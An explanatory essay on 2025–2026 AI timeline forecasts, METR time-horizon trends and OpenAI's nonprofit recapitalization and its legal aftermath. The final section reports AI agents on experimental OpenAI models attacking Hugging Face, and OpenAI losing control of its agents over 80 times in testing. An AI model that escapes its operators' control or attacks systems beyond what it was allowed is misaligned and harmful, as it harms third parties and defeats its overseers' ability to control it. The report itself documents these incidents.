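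The choice of doubling time makes a large difference even over one year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, roughly 400 days after GPT-5. Over that period, a doubling time of 135 days would raise the horizon from 2.25 hours to about 17.5 hours, while a doubling time of 210 days would raise it to about 8.4 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled slightly more than four times in those 400 days, or once every 96 days. This was faster than either of Greenblatt's rates, and much faster than the 170-day doubling time he expected.

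The comparison is rough because METR changed its tests in between. Its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it added much longer ones for the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Even the older figures were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

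The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human task times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas beyond that range longer tasks are harder. GPT-4o's horizon was about 9 minutes, so some of the growth in 2024 was easier to achieve than it looked. This does not apply to the growth since GPT-5, which is beyond that range.

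### What GPT-5 could show about scaling

Mowshowitz thought that GPT-5 was a good release spoiled by OpenAI's hype and a botched launch. The thinking version was among the best models available, and it improved on o3 by about as much as one should expect after a few months. People who remembered the leap to GPT-4 were comparing GPT-5 with a model more than two years old, but they had already seen most of the progress since then in o1 and o3. A faulty router also gave many of them the fast version first. He worried that officials in Washington would take the disappointment as proof that AGI was far off. METR's measurement supports him, since GPT-5 was close to the trend.

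Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong member who works on the theory of AI alignment, had argued in March 2025 that language models would not scale to AGI. He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4, and that much larger successors would continue the pattern. He expected reinforcement learning to produce impressive results where a program can check the answer, but he didn't expect the skill to carry over to open-ended work. Benchmark scores would keep rising while the models remained poor at long, unfamiliar tasks. He thought AGI would need a different approach, which someone would probably find in the 2030s.

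GPT-5 didn't show which of the two was right, because both expected a solid gain on checkable software tasks. Work that is hard to check automatically provides a better test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ruthenis was right to expect a gap of this kind. But progress to week-long software tasks is hard to reconcile with his prediction that later models would bring only minor improvements, and a gap in 2026 doesn't show that language models can never close it.

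GPT-5 could not show whether scaling up pretraining still worked, though many people also treated it as a test of that. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Companies had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on all later training. The RL methods behind reasoning models then let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could instead spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. OpenAI was short of time and of computing power for experiments, so it applied these methods to a smaller model.

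A disappointing GPT-5 was not evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, since OpenAI had not tried one. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5 had no substantially better pretrained model underneath, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected an extra dollar to bring more improvement if spent on RL than on pretraining. Epoch AI agreed that RL had been the better investment, but thought RL spending couldn't grow at the same rate for much more than a year. Tripling it had added little to the total budget while RL was a small part of it, but would soon nearly triple the total. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

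### Ord on the cost of reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Ord made a much more pessimistic argument about the same limit on the EA Forum. He began with two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale the RL line was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's chart for o3 roughly confirmed this, with a 10,000-fold increase raising accuracy from 26% to 88%. As a rule, ten times more RL compute raised accuracy as much as three times more inference compute.

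To compare RL with pretraining, he used earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training, the usual step from one GPT generation to the next. RL needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, so a step of that size would take six powers of ten, or about a millionfold increase in RL.

Companies had barely noticed the cost of scaling RL because they started with so little of it. If RL cost 1% as much as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that the two costs were already equal for its Grok 4. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before scaling RL became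 expensive. After that, he expected progress from more compute to come mostly from letting models think for longer, which costs money on every use, and he thought timelines should lengthen.

Commenters criticized the evidence more than the arithmetic. xAI's chart had no numbers. Ord's comparisons between models couldn't isolate the effect of RL, because developers had also changed the underlying model, the other training and the test settings. Another member cited new research suggesting that the returns to RL depend heavily on the training recipe, so results from the first recipes might be a poor guide to later ones. One commenter also repeated a point from the o3 debate, that spending on inference can improve later models.

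The best defence of Ord came from a member who objected to extrapolating trends without considering their causes. The member argued that somebody may always invent a better method, but nobody can say whether that will take 2 years or 20. If the known causes of a trend are about to run out, people who expect it to continue need to explain what will replace them. That is a fair demand, though Ord was also extrapolating, largely from one company's results on one competition.

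The slowdown has not happened so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models, though mostly in programming and mathematics. METR's time horizons grew faster in the year after Ord's essay than in the year before it. Ord may still have been right about RL's returns at the time, since developers could have kept up the pace by finding better training recipes, spending more on inference or returning to larger pretraining runs. His forecast assumed that they would not do enough of this.

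### How the forecasts changed in 2026

Pessimism about the trend lasted through the autumn. Just after Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 113 minutes, below GPT-5, a LessWrong member wrote in the thread *tdko's shortform* that the faster exponential some people expected had not held up, but admitted that new results might soon prove this wrong. Someone replying objected to comparing different companies' models, because Anthropic's own had gone from 68 minutes to 113.

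The next results were much higher. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also plotted a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but METR's November figure shows no sign of this.

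In April, Greenblatt reversed himself in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raising his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, higher than before GPT-5. He had been especially surprised by AI performance on very large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, someone calculated that the newer trend brought reliable month-long tasks only about six months closer than his August post had, yet he had moved his median for full automation by two years. The time-horizon trend therefore can't explain most of the change.

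In April, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. His group was also losing confidence in time horizons as a forecasting tool. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that nobody knew what horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies.

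The largest revision came in November, after METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the increase to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. This means AI so good that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In November, all of them expected one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

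Mowshowitz had defended GPT-5 by arguing that it was on trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson also moved strongly towards expecting shorter timelines, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of compute for experiments might still hold back automated researchers.

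Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind these revisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those it could handle at Google. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real projects are messier. A constant gap would delay the forecasts by only a few doublings. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown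 much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the forecasts have the wrong growth rate for the work they cover.

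## Nonprofit control and the October 2025 recapitalization

If AGI might arrive within a few years, it mattered who controlled a company trying to build it and who would receive the profits. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept full control of it and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, which allowed the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023.

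OpenAI also capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit, so if a first investor's $10 million stake earned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that if the company succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would return to the world.

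The caps on investors' returns may have been less strict than they seemed. The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and an EA Forum commenter calculated that a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 250 times by 2030 and 9,540 times by 2050. The commenter also thought the original cap had been too low. OpenAI's valuation had grown about a hundredfold since 2019, so the first investors might already have reached that cap.

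### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund health care, education and science. Investors were pressing for a change and could reportedly reclaim $20 billion if OpenAI did not convert by the end of 2025, and another $6.6 billion, with interest, if it had not converted by October 2026.

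The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block the plan because they make sure charities in their states keep to their purposes. By January 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking how OpenAI would move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also suing to stop the conversion. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that Bonta's office did not see how the suit served the public interest.

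Opponents disagreed about what a good outcome would be. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* describes a petition in which more than fifty organisations asked Bonta to halt the conversion until he had valued the nonprofit's assets and made OpenAI transfer that sum to independent charities. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained serious misconceptions.

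Another letter, "Not for Private Gain", argued against asking for a fair price, because no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, led the effort, and the signatories included Nobel laureates, legal scholars and other former employees. A former employee made the same argument to Garrison Lovely, a journalist who crossposts his newsletter to the EA Forum, asking him to imagine a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology that owned a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943. No grant budget would give the charity as much influence as that stake.

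### The May 2025 decision

In May 2025 Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. He said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The company would still become a PBC, and Altman wrote to staff that ordinary shares would replace the capped-profit structure. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but that he now expected there to be many AGI companies.

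Lovely doubted this explanation. If competition really ruled out enormous profits, the caps would never take effect and investors would have little reason to want them gone. He made four predictions on the EA Forum:

1. Ordinary stock with uncapped returns would replace the profit caps.
2. OpenAI would not have to repay the $26.6 billion, because investors would approve the new plan in return for the end of the caps.
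3. The company would compensate the nonprofit with tens of billions of dollars.
4. The nonprofit would spend most of that money on OpenAI's services for other nonprofits and for governments, favouring those that could make trouble for the company.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, found the compromise acceptable in principle but feared that the nonprofit's control would be mostly nominal. He relied on an analysis by Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. Under the old structure, the nonprofit could manage the company directly. Wiblin argued that if it had only special voting shares, it could choose the directors but might not be able to decide whether to release a model. Investors could also sue a PBC for neglecting their interests. Brockman had said in 2019 that OpenAI chose its unusual structure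 over a PBC partly so that it could write full nonprofit control into the rules.

Mowshowitz did see one practical benefit in even a weak nonprofit, which was that it could protect executives from investors, but only if the executives wanted to put safety before profit. He did not expect the board to restrain Altman if Altman acted recklessly.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision a win for the public but regretted that OpenAI had made it only under pressure. Hedley was less sure. He asked whether the company's commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to its mission and who would own the technology it developed, neither of which the announcement explained.

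### The terms

The attorneys general kept negotiating through the summer. In September they wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots' conversations with children and reminded it that they still had to review the plan, according to *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025). On 28 October, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had completed the recapitalization, replacing the old claims on its profits with ordinary shares.

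The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Their returns were uncapped. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. Altman received no shares, although he had been rumoured to be getting a large stake.

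Microsoft's previous licence to OpenAI's models would have ended when OpenAI reached AGI. The new one runs until 2032 and includes models built after AGI. An independent panel must confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, described the conditions set by the two attorneys general. The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk rules would permit the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation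 director must also be off that board.

California put its conditions in a signed memorandum of understanding. The Foundation must give Attorney General Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the PBC's control or mission, and must pay for the experts he hires to review the change. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents these concessions as ensuring that OpenAI uses charitable assets for their intended purpose.

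### Was it a theft?

Mowshowitz was fairly satisfied with the rules on control but not with what the nonprofit received. He argued that most of OpenAI's value lay in the small chance of gigantic profits, which the caps had reserved for the nonprofit. He thought the nonprofit had lost at least $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, by exchanging that claim for 26% of the shares.

This can be checked roughly with an estimate he cites from the columnist Matt Levine that the caps would let investors take about $272 billion in total. Everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, which by the end reportedly held only about 2% of the profits below the caps. If we ignore that 2%, the 26% stake is worth more than the old claim if OpenAI pays its owners less than about $370 billion in total, and worth less if it pays them more.

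Suppose OpenAI will eventually pay its owners either $5 trillion or $200 billion. The table shows the nonprofit's average return, without the warrant, for different chances of the larger sum.

| Chance of $5 trillion | Average total payout | Old claim | 26% stake | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $248 billion | $47 billion | $64 billion | +$17 billion |
| 6.25% | $500 billion | $296 billion | $130 billion | −$166 billion |
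| 20% | $1,160 billion | $946 billion | $302 billion | −$644 billion |

The nonprofit loses money if the chance of the larger sum is above about 1.5%. The middle row matches OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time and shows a very large loss, though a smaller one than Mowshowitz claimed. At that valuation, a loss of $250 billion would mean that the nonprofit had previously owned 76% of the company's value. A loss of $500 billion would be impossible, since everyone else's shares together were worth only $370 billion. Mowshowitz at first thought the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share. He corrected this but kept his estimates. His higher estimate, a $500 billion loss, would require a valuation nearer the $1 trillion that OpenAI reportedly hoped for when it went public.

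The result also depends on whether the caps on investors' returns rose over time. If they rose by 20% a year, the $272 billion total would reach about $1.7 trillion by 2035, and the loss in the middle row would shrink to about $77 billion. If they stayed fixed, investors could never have taken more than $272 billion, so at least $228 billion of the $500 billion valuation belonged to the nonprofit. It received $130 billion, so it lost at least $98 billion, whatever the odds of huge profits.

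A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that the old structure had no future, because investors since 2023 had put in their money on the understanding that OpenAI would become a fairly normal company. Without the change, the reader argued, it would have been "half doomed". In the example, refusing to convert would have been the worse choice if it had cut the chance of the $5 trillion outcome from 6.25% to below about 2.75%. Mowshowitz's post had already argued that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without removing the caps for old ones. He also thought few investors would demand refunds on shares that had since risen so much. This is a strong answer about refunds, but it doesn't show that new investors would have accepted the rest of the old structure.

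The warrant could make up some of the loss, because it pays out in the outcomes where the caps would have been worth most. An EA Forum post on the new structure guessed that it might add 5 to 25 percentage points to the Foundation's stake. But even at the top of that range, a 51% stake in a $5 trillion company would be worth about $2.6 trillion, compared with about $4.7 trillion under fixed caps.

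In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, said that outsiders couldn't tell whether the warrant roughly replaced the caps or was nearly worthless. He took some comfort from reports that Delaware's attorney general had hired her own financial advisers. She had made her approval conditional on their finding the deal fair. Judging by the public figures, the nonprofit probably gave up a great deal of money. Calling this "theft" is harder to defend, because two regulators whose job was to protect the charity had examined the exchange and allowed it.

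### What control remained

Whitmer thought the deal was clearly better than the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have had almost no power. He found it harder to call the deal good compared with OpenAI's existing structure, and easy to call it bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. The attorneys general had won real concessions, including a majority of independent directors and the survival of OpenAI's charter. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

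He called the end of the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI a "poignant loss". The PBC can now sell AGI like any other product, and so can Microsoft, which the nonprofit does not control. This largely answers Hedley's question about who would own the technology. As for his other question, the mission outranks profit on safety and security but not on the rest of the business. Mowshowitz quoted a warning from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI might therefore minimize the number of decisions it classifies as safety matters.

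Whitmer's main worry about the safety committee was whether its members would use their powers. The committee had four part-time members and no staff of its own, and stopping a release could cost the company billions of dollars.

The EA Forum post on the structure was more optimistic. Its author thought the committee was stronger than anything Anthropic was required to have, and that the deal was about the best possible once OpenAI had decided to convert. The author also thought it more likely than not that the Foundation would eventually have a truly independent board, less loyal to Altman than the current one. The rules did not require this, since nearly all the directors could keep serving on both boards.

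In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, as its second director without a seat on the PBC's board. Whitmer had wondered whether that place would go to a real expert, and it did. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, reports that the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. It also reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, and D'Angelo was on the safety committee when OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that a coalition of critics asked Bonta to look into the contract.

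### Lovely's predictions after a year

Lovely was right that OpenAI would remove the caps. He also appears to have been right that investors would not take back their $26.6 billion. OpenAI converted two months before the earlier deadline. Wiblin had noticed in May that SoftBank, which led the $40 billion round, seemed to require only shares in a PBC and an end to the caps.

He was right to expect compensation, but his estimate of tens of billions of dollars was too low. The Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion, though it came as shares rather than cash and replaced the nonprofit's whole financial claim, not only its rights under the caps.

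The evidence so far doesn't support Lovely's prediction that the nonprofit would spend most of the money on OpenAI's services. The Foundation first committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which covers technical protection against AI's risks. Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* a later announcement of $1 billion a year for Alzheimer's research, child-safety protections for ChatGPT and other causes. At that rate the $25 billion would last 25 years. Paying for ChatGPT protections would benefit OpenAI's product, but it is different from buying OpenAI's services for other charities. Without a breakdown of the grants, nobody can rule out that some of the money returns to the company as Lovely expected.

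### Musk's verdict and California's lawsuit

Mowshowitz had called Musk's lawsuit the last major obstacle to the conversion. Musk had sought $150 billion, but a jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the attorneys general. In a letter published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to examine whether the Foundation was following the memorandum and to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

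Bonta did sue OpenAI, but over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. He opened an investigation in September and filed the suit on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. His office says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab had found (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

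The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the 2025 commitments. Bonta could have used these laws against OpenAI without the memorandum. In the opening pages, his office accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies, without mentioning the memorandum. Bonta could still cite the commitments as evidence, since California's unfair-competition law covers deceptive conduct.

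The agreement was still relevant to the break-in. Most of the debate in 2025 concerned the safety committee's power to stop a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee could also review safety practices during development, so the Foundation had the right to examine how OpenAI ran such tests. California has named the Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI, the company it was supposed to oversee.
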